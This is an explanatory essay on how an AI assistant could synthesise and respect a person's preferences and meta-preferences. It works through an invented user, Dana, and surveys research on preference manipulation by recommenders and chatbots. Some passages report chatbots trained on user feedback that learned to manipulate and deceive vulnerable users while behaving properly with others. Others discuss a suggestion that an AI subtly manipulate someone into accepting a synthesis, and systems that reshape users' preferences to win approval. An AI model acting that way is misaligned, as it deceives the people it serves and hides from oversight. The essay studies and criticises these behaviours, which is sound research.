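The system could ask Dana what rate she wants. Armstrong's procedure allows for this, because it includes preferences about the synthesis itself. But her answer would be another preference that needs a weight. Suppose the designers start with a rate of 10 per cent, Dana asks for 20, and the system gives her request a weight of 1. If the designers' default has a weight of 2, the average rate is 13.3 per cent and the piano wins. If it has a weight of 4, the average is 12 per cent and videos win. Armstrong acknowledges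 that this default weight is critical in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where he works through his procedure for an imaginary sorting robot.

Armstrong's general answer, in *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, is to copy how people actually trade preferences off against each other. This works well for preferences on the same level. If Dana regularly gives up half an hour of sleep for an hour of piano, the system has a rate for sleep and piano. It works less well between levels because the evidence conflicts. A rate based on what she does at nine in the evening will favour videos, since she watches them then, while one based on her Sunday plans will favour the piano.

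The result depends on the form of the rule as well as the rate. In the robot example, meta-preferences add to or subtract from weights, and no weight can fall below zero. Under that rule, videos would have a weight of 6 − 2 = 4 and the piano 4 + 1 = 5. The limit at zero is sensible, because not wanting to care about something differs from wanting its opposite. For example, a man who wishes he didn't worry about being fat does not want to be fat.

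Subtraction can remove weaker preferences entirely, though. Armstrong's robot sorts objects into bins and has some weaker preferences about a conveyor belt, but its meta-preference that only the bins should matter eliminates them. Similarly, Dana might have twelve small pleasures that each weigh 1, and a meta-preference, weighing 2, that only self-improvement should count. Subtracting 2 from each pleasure removes all twelve, even though their combined weight is six times that of the meta-preference.

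Armstrong aims for an adequate synthesis, not an elegant or uniquely correct one. He hopes that the many arbitrary choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version will avoid disasters. He also thinks preferences rarely conflict so completely that no compromise exists. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games. This is a fair defence in Dana's case, since an evening of either activity does her no great harm. It is less reassuring when a person must make a single irreversible choice, such as whether to have children.

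### Adding up and taking the minimum

Adding weighted preferences together also works for only some of the things people want. Armstrong values reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, and he would be content to work only on whichever he could do more to reduce. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if he never read again, however generous he became.

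He calls wants like these identity preferences because they concern the kind of person someone wants to be. Suppose Dana wants to be a musician and a good sister. One year scores 9 for music and 1 for being a good sister, and another scores 5 and 4. The first year is better if we add the scores, 10 to 9, but the second is better if we compare each year's lower score, 4 to 1. If she thinks no amount of music makes up for neglecting her sister, the lower score reflects her preferences better than the sum.

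A strict minimum ignores any improvement in the better score, so Armstrong suggests a smooth version in which the lower score mostly decides. The formula he sketched averages the two scores, giving each score s a weight of e^(−s). It rates the balanced year about 4.3 and the lopsided one about 1.0. However, if Dana's music improved from 5 to 9 in the balanced year, the formula would lower its rating to about 4.0. Another standard formula avoids this:

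−ln(e^(−a) + e^(−b))

It rates the balanced year about 3.7, and about 4.0 after the improvement.

Combining scores by any kind of minimum requires a natural zero for each score. Adding 5 to every score for being a good sister doesn't change any ranking by sum. But the two years' scores become (9, 6) and (5, 9), so the lopsided year now has the higher minimum, 6 to 5. Armstrong suggests setting the zero at what a person regards as the status quo. He is also unsure what to do when someone disowns an identity preference. Reducing its weight to nothing might be wrong, since it would still be a central part of who she is. The system could instead raise its zero, so that the preference is easier to satisfy and matters less.

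### Preferences that refer to themselves

Preferences can be combined from the top level down only if every meta-preference is about preferences below it, but some meta-preferences also apply to themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so it could repeatedly increase its own weight. "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so it could repeatedly reduce its own weight.

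In his earlier version, Armstrong ruled out direct self-endorsement and handled loops by averaging. Suppose Dana thinks "I should be less hard on myself", with a weight of 4, and "I should distrust thoughts that let me off", with a weight of 2. Each point of leniency lowers distrust by half a point, and each point of distrust lowers leniency by one. Counting leniency first leaves leniency at 4 and distrust at 0, while counting distrust first leaves both at 2. Averaging the two results gives leniency 3 and distrust 1.

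This method always produces an answer, but Armstrong says it offers no real insight. Counting each order equally is another choice by the designer. His 2019 agenda leaves contradictory self-reference as an open problem. He thinks the purely logical paradoxes are solvable and worries more about a common human reaction.

### "You're not the boss of me"

Many people reject values because someone else has imposed them. If the assistant tells Dana, "This is what you really want", she may disagree even when it has described her well. She then prefers to reject any result of the procedure, including one that takes this preference into account.

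Armstrong replies in part that if she would object equally to every possible synthesis, the system may ignore her objection because it doesn't help to choose between them. If she would object more to some than to others, the system can look for one she minds less. This is right for choosing between syntheses, but the designers could also build no synthesis, or build one that only advises her when she asks. A dislike of being told what she wants counts in favour of those options.

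He also compares her reaction to a gratification, since she objects to how the result came about and not to the result itself. This suggests letting her help construct the synthesis, for example by revising a first draft over several conversations. He also suggests that if the designers were confident the synthesis was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would rebel more and trust the system less. Her acceptance would also no longer be evidence that the synthesis described her well.

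### People with terrible meta-preferences

Another critic worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. A fanatic may wish he felt less pity for his enemies, and a procedure that strengthens the preferences he endorses will weaken that pity. The critic also argued that if some moral truths hold for everyone, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values can't all be right.

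Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to preferences than to meta-preferences. This would help Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim is better than his conscience. But if meta-preferences get little enough weight to protect Huck's sympathy, that would do little for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who needs his disapproval of the craving to weigh heavily. Designers who use different weights for Huck and the addict must rely on their own values to decide whose disapproval deserves respect.

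The procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, so it might remove part of Huck's conscience, but it does not remove cruelty. Armstrong says that if a person is evil, the synthesis of that person's preferences will be evil too. He suggests dealing with this when combining the values of different people, perhaps by first removing any wish for others to be worse off. The agenda does not include that step, since it covers only one person at a time.

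### How far to extrapolate

Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together. Armstrong describes his one-step questions as a tentative first step in that direction. He stops there because he wants the answers to come from people much as they are now. He would extrapolate further only as far as a person already wants, so a philosopher who cares deeply about consistency would get a more consistent synthesis than Dana would.

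Armstrong thinks that giving more weight to philosophy or extrapolation makes the result more coherent but also more likely to lose something people care about. Extrapolated volition does have an advantage with Huck. If he knew more and thought longer, he might see that slavery is wrong. His answers to a few short questions in the week he meets Jim would mostly reflect what he learned at home.

The difficulty is that people can develop in many directions. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers what someone would want if she became poor. She doesn't have that preference now and may never have it, and what she would want could depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had made her poor. Averaging over possible futures doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that in five years Dana will give the piano a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If a system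 gives it a weight of 5 today, that won't match her future weight in either case.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts more broadly that an idealised self can provide a privileged standard of value. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to imagined versions of themselves. But he thinks a person can't just try to match her idealised self, because she also has to create herself. If so, a system that extrapolates Dana's values might show her several people she could become, but it could not determine which one she should obey.

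### Better and worse models of a person

Armstrong and Steiner both doubt that there is a single true set of preferences. One of Armstrong's examples came from a conversation in which the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell asked how to work out the goals of a hierarchical system, such as a corporation. A corporation's departments don't all act to maximise shareholder value, and Hadfield-Menell wondered whether one could still tell from its behaviour and internal structure that maximising shareholder value was its true goal.

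Armstrong simplified the problem to a robot that has to put a box into storage. A high-level planner calls a lower-level routine to move another box out of the way, and the routine turns on music first. In one version of the program, the routine wrongly predicts that the music will help it grip the box. In another, the routine has a goal of its own called "enjoyment", which the music satisfies. The robot behaves the same way in both versions, but turning on the music is clearly a mistake only in the first.

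In the version where the routine has its own goal, Armstrong thinks the system's true goal is underspecified and could be storage, music or a mixture. If another part of the robot kept recommending changes that removed the music, he would count that as a strong meta-preference for storage alone. In a corporation, the legal and personnel departments may instead protect decent working conditions, even when these cost shareholders money. Dana's attraction to videos might resemble the routine with its own goal. If so, studying her brain could show that the attraction isn't a mistake, but not whether it is one of her real preferences.

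Steiner takes this further in *Goodhart*, the conclusion to a series of essays on value learning. He argues that even complete knowledge of someone's brain allows different inferences about what they want. Several models of a person may be acceptable, and nobody can check them against a set of true values. Some can still be better than others, because people care about how others interpret them. If Dana wants people to take her seriously, a model that treated everything she said about her habits as noise would be worse. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the correct exchange rate between her levels of preference, though some rates would describe her in ways she would reject.

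This is circular, as Steiner accepts, because a system has to model Dana to learn how she wants it to model her. A system that starts by trusting her complaints about the videos will conclude that she wants it to trust them, while one that starts by trusting her behaviour may notice that she ignores advice and conclude that she wants to be left alone. Each conclusion would be consistent with the assumption that led to it, so designers would have to choose the starting point with some care.

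Armstrong agrees that preferences need to be constructed, and Steiner says many of these ideas are more Armstrong's than his own, but they disagree about how to proceed. In his 2019 comments, Steiner objected that Armstrong's agenda has too many parts designed by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced hand-made features with large models and more computing power, and he expects value learning to improve the same way. He also distrusts what people say about how to combine their preferences, because they often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

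But more computing power won't guarantee that a system finds values. Steiner points out that values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system that learned only to predict might do better by modelling Dana's cells, and that model wouldn't include "wants to practise". A commenter replied that people's brains also work in different ways, yet visitors to a foreign country learn its values reasonably well, and that a machine could ask whenever its models disagreed. That should work for familiar questions, but Steiner worries about unfamiliar ones, such as whether becoming a cyborg counts as staying healthy. People who agree about everyday cases may answer these very differently.

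### What researchers have built since 2019

Armstrong estimated that his approach had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other methods. His sorting robot example, published in October 2019, works through the procedure from partial preferences to a utility function. However, he invented the robot and its preferences, and assumed that machine learning would group similar answers correctly. The example therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not that they would work on a person.

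It also revealed a gap, because being able to sort blue eggs and red cubes doesn't settle what the robot should do with a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly red, or put it in a new bin between the other two. Armstrong's later work concentrated on problems of this kind. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes his attempts to get an AI to extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as when a system that recognises hot dogs is shown a new combination of sausage and bread. A synthesis would need this ability to apply Dana's wish about videos to new entertainment that is only partly like them.

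Other researchers have tested methods that resemble parts of the agenda, such as Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' separately scored values. Neither method gives a preference more or less weight depending on whether the person approves of having it, so neither tests how to weigh meta-preferences against ordinary preferences.

Researchers could test the rate by giving people two weeks of suggestions at 10 per cent and two weeks at 20, then asking which rate they would keep. The researchers would have to ask at several times of day, because Dana might choose 20 per cent at breakfast and 10 per cent with her phone in her hand.

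## Whose endorsement counts when the system changes the person?

Asking people which rate they would keep works only if two weeks of suggestions have not changed their judgement. If the assistant spent those weeks showing Dana videos she found irresistible, she might choose the lower rate at breakfast too, because she no longer minded the videos.

An assistant can raise Dana's approval by doing what she approves of or by changing what she approves of. Training that rewards later approval rewards both, and changing her may be easier. The stranger who altered Dana's brain while she slept did it on purpose, but training can produce an assistant that changes her without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever led to higher scores.

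Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a company checking typical conversations could easily miss the problem. The experiment shows that chatbots trained this way learn such tactics when they work, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often the tactics would work on people. Tricking someone into a thumbs up also needn't change what she values.

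### A person whose preferences can move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to study the deeper kind of change. The standard model has one fixed reward function. In the extended model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. She may then score the same event differently before and after θ changes, and the designer has to choose which scores count.

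In an invented example, an app can either push videos at Dana for a week or leave her alone. By her present standards, a week of pushing is worth −3 and a quiet week 1. Pushing makes her a devoted viewer from the following week, and a quiet week turns her back. By a devoted viewer's standards, a week of pushing is worth 4 and a quiet week 0. Over four weeks, the totals are:

| Whose standards count | Push every week | Leave her alone |
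|---|---|---|
| Dana as she is at the start | −12 | 4 |
| Dana as she is at the end | 16 | 4 |
| Dana as she is each week | −3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 4 |

Judging each week by the Dana who lives through it lets three good weeks outweigh one bad one, even though the method seems fair. Over only two weeks, pushing her would score 1 and leaving her alone would score 2, so the app would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person has two possible selves and can't change back. If the changed person's average score can be higher than any the unchanged person could reach, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

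Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets attention immediately, and users stop trusting the recommendations only later, so a short-sighted system would choose clickbait. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to week-by-week judgement, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by Dana's final standards is worse. Even over a single week, pushing scores 4 and leaving her alone scores 1, because the Dana who judges is already a devoted viewer. People often understand what they want better in hindsight, but that is a good reason to consult the final self only if the system didn't produce the hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this aim to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already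 have flattered or persuaded them.

Her initial standards give the right answer in the table, but they can go wrong in other ways. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and draw him back if he drifts away. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

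A system that follows a person's initial standards can even change them into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he loathes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original ambition.

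### Changes acceptable to every self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims and find that each either permits influence the person may not want or rules out too much. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. If several plans pass this test, the system must not choose one when some selves would rate another passing plan higher and none would rate it lower.

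If Dana and the devoted viewer would both like fewer advertisements, the app could remove them. It could never push videos, because each week of pushing is worse by Dana's present standards. But the rule also gives a veto to people who don't exist. If Dana asked for help with practising, and the devoted viewer she might have become would find that help annoying, the assistant would have to refuse. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often lead to inaction, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

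We can't tell from the numbers alone which aim is right. We could replace "push videos" in the table with "take her to a chamber music group", where Dana dreads the first week and then comes to love playing with other people. Every total would stay the same, but many people would now want the assistant to push. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example, so they doubt that a formula will settle which influence is legitimate.

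Their model also has no explicit place for a meta-preference. Each reward function scores an action and its effect on the world, but not a change from one θ to another. Dana's present self can give a low score to being shown videos, but she can't score losing her taste for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in θ directly. Dana could then give a high score to losing the taste and a low score to an app strengthening it. The devoted viewer would score the same changes differently, though, so the designer would still have to choose whose scores to use.

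### Judging a life from its end

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* argues that because AI systems inevitably shape what people want, designers should govern that influence rather than hope to eliminate it. Their model tracks the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences in all four layers, from short-term wants to values. It also separates what the system does from how it presents things, so a designer could tell whether Dana's taste changed because of the videos an algorithm chose or because the next one started automatically.

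The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change her. One limit, reflective endorsement, is that she must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events, judged by her preferences at the end of some period. Her dissatisfaction counts as high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative.

This rule suits the piano, since Dana may be glad of all the tedious practice once she can play the piece. It suits the videos much less well. Suppose an assistant could steer her year in either of two directions, and that we could measure how far she would endorse each on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

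| | Dana's initial self | Dana's final self |
|---|---|---|
| Course A: she learns the piece and watches fewer videos | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Course B: she becomes a devoted viewer | 0.1 | 0.95 |

A system that sought the highest final endorsement would choose B. Limiting final dissatisfaction instead doesn't solve the problem, and a stricter limit can make it worse. If dissatisfaction is 1 minus endorsement, A leaves Dana with 0.3 and B with 0.05. A limit of 0.4 allows both courses, but a limit of 0.2 allows only B.

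Requiring at least 0.5 from both selves would admit only A, but it would also forbid some growth that Dana would later be glad of. Suppose a third course is to join a choir. She finds choirs faintly ridiculous and endorses joining one at 0.3, but after a year of singing she would endorse it at 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let her join the choir and still exclude B, but it would also admit any manipulation that she initially endorsed at 0.3 or more.

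### The other limits

Kanwal and Tran propose four more limits and call all five "meta-preferences". They use the word in a different sense, because designers would impose these limits whether or not Dana had any such preference about her own wants.

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. An assistant could reduce Dana's conflict by helping her practise or by making her stop minding the videos. A devoted viewer who is proud of watching has very little inner conflict, so this limit may favour course B over the long run.

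Epistemic integrity forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. It would stop an app from falsely telling Dana that adults can't learn the piano. But course B needs no false beliefs, since funny videos alone might be enough.

Under empowerment, a system that is unsure what a person wants must preserve her options, including her ability to change her mind. This counts against B if devoted viewers rarely lose the taste. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment, and a system that was confident about Dana's preferences would have less reason to preserve her options.

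Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence, which compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limits the total difference over time. Suppose Dana's liking for practice would have stayed at 4 out of 10, but a good assistant raises it to 6 in the first week and it stays there. The gap is 2 points every week, so the total reaches a limit of 50 after 25 weeks, although her taste has not changed since the first. An equally large change in her taste for videos would reach the limit just as quickly. A second limit is meant to restrict the speed of change, but its formula restricts the size of the gap at each moment, so a sudden change could pass if it was small enough.

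The choice of baseline matters as much as the allowance. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, and they admit that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences involve addiction. A baseline is also hard to find once many people use the same systems. If Dana's friends have all become devoted viewers, her life without the app would still include their enthusiasm for it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies this problem across a population, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and social networks.

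Nobody has yet tested whether the five limits work together. Kanwal and Tran offer a theoretical sketch and leave open how to measure the layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, and how much change to allow. As a modest first test, researchers could predict how a month with an assistant would change people's tastes and then check the predictions, since all five limits depend on such forecasts.

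### Welcome changes and unwelcome ones

Dana could say in advance which kinds of change she would welcome. She can't endorse choir singing yet, but she might endorse trying things that friends recommend, and reject being worn down by an app. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender needs this information to respect its users' autonomy.

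They criticise technical proposals that try to prevent manipulation by looking only at what caused a change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), for example, proposes predicting how a recommender would alter its users' preferences and penalising it for straying from "safe" shifts. In the paper's tests, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to those shifts. But according to Ashton and Franklin, the paper defines natural shifts as those that would follow from random recommendations. By that definition, a person who used an app to develop a taste for opera would have shifted unnaturally, even if she installed it for that purpose.

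Ashton and Franklin sort preferences by whether the person likes having them. Dana's videos are a guilty pleasure, because she enjoys them but wishes she didn't. Someone who dislikes exercise but wishes he liked it has the opposite problem.

They also distinguish disapproving of a taste from wanting it to change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A person can also be a little ashamed of a favourite film and have no wish to stop loving it. An assistant that tried to remove every guilty pleasure would therefore overstep.

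People also have views about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Dana might be happy to lose her taste for videos by discovering better things to do, but object if an assistant made the videos subtly duller without telling her. She would lose the taste either way, so this is a process preference about her own development.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This comparison fits a violent film better than it fits Dana's evenings, because one more video hardly changes her taste. She could reasonably agree to each of three hundred videos and still object to their combined effect on her. A useful request for consent would have to describe the effect of the whole month's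 viewing.

A recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred. If it had inferred from Dana's viewing that she loved 1970s musicals, she could reply that she had only been watching them with a visiting aunt. This would let her correct mistakes and might prompt her to say which tastes she would rather not have.

However, Ashton and Franklin recognise that a system which had to obey people's meta-preferences might try to change those instead. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, while a chronic illness might change both. But a wish's stability in everyday life is weak evidence that it would withstand a system that gained from changing it. Their paper is a short argument with no experiment, and they leave open how easily a recommender could change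 meta-preferences.

Designers could reduce the risk by recording what Dana says about acceptable changes before she starts using the system, and keeping that record out of the training signal. The record would go out of date, so she would need to be able to revise it, perhaps after a few weeks without the app, but somebody would still have to judge whether a revision reflected better thinking. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that making this judgment requires understanding why a preference changed. A system can give Dana's later answers more weight if she has thought more carefully, or use noise-tolerant methods if her answers merely fluctuate. Neither approach is designed for a steady change that the system caused.

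### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Long-term evidence about how AI systems change people's values is scarce, but one large study shows where people's approval might mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a person by distorting her beliefs, replacing her value judgements or leading her to act against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they counted people who repeatedly asked the chatbot whether their partner was a bad person, or who had it write their messages to that partner word for word.

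Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

These figures are rough because a version of Claude did the classifying. Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Asking for advice is also often sensible. The researchers stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and people may be glad to hand over decisions they don't want to make.

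The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so the risk did not generally put people off. We can't conclude that people liked the disempowering part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

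The pattern changed when a transcript showed signs that harm had already occurred. Some people had sent their partners or relatives messages written by the chatbot, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which people had acted against their values in this way were rated well below average. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret that people expressed. But the result suggests that people may rate a conversation very differently before and after they send a message.

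By contrast, most people who had adopted false beliefs still expressed those beliefs and showed no regret. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, and had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Conversations of this kind received above-average ratings. Waiting for the person's later verdict would not have helped in these cases, at least within the same conversation.

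The evidence is mixed on whether training on ratings makes all this worse, as it can with flattery. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked those scored highest by a program trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The program's scores therefore did not favour such answers, as the thumbs-up data apparently did, but selecting by them did not correct the problem either.

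The study examined single conversations, so it could not follow anyone's values over months. It found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements in the main sample. The researchers caution that they could detect such a case only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might see nothing to report.

Asking for ratings a week later would catch more of the people who regretted a message, and checking the facts could catch those who believed in a conspiracy. Neither would help much if Dana became a devoted viewer, because she would be satisfied a week later and might have no false beliefs. The best evidence that the app had changed her against her wishes would be a record of what she had wanted before.
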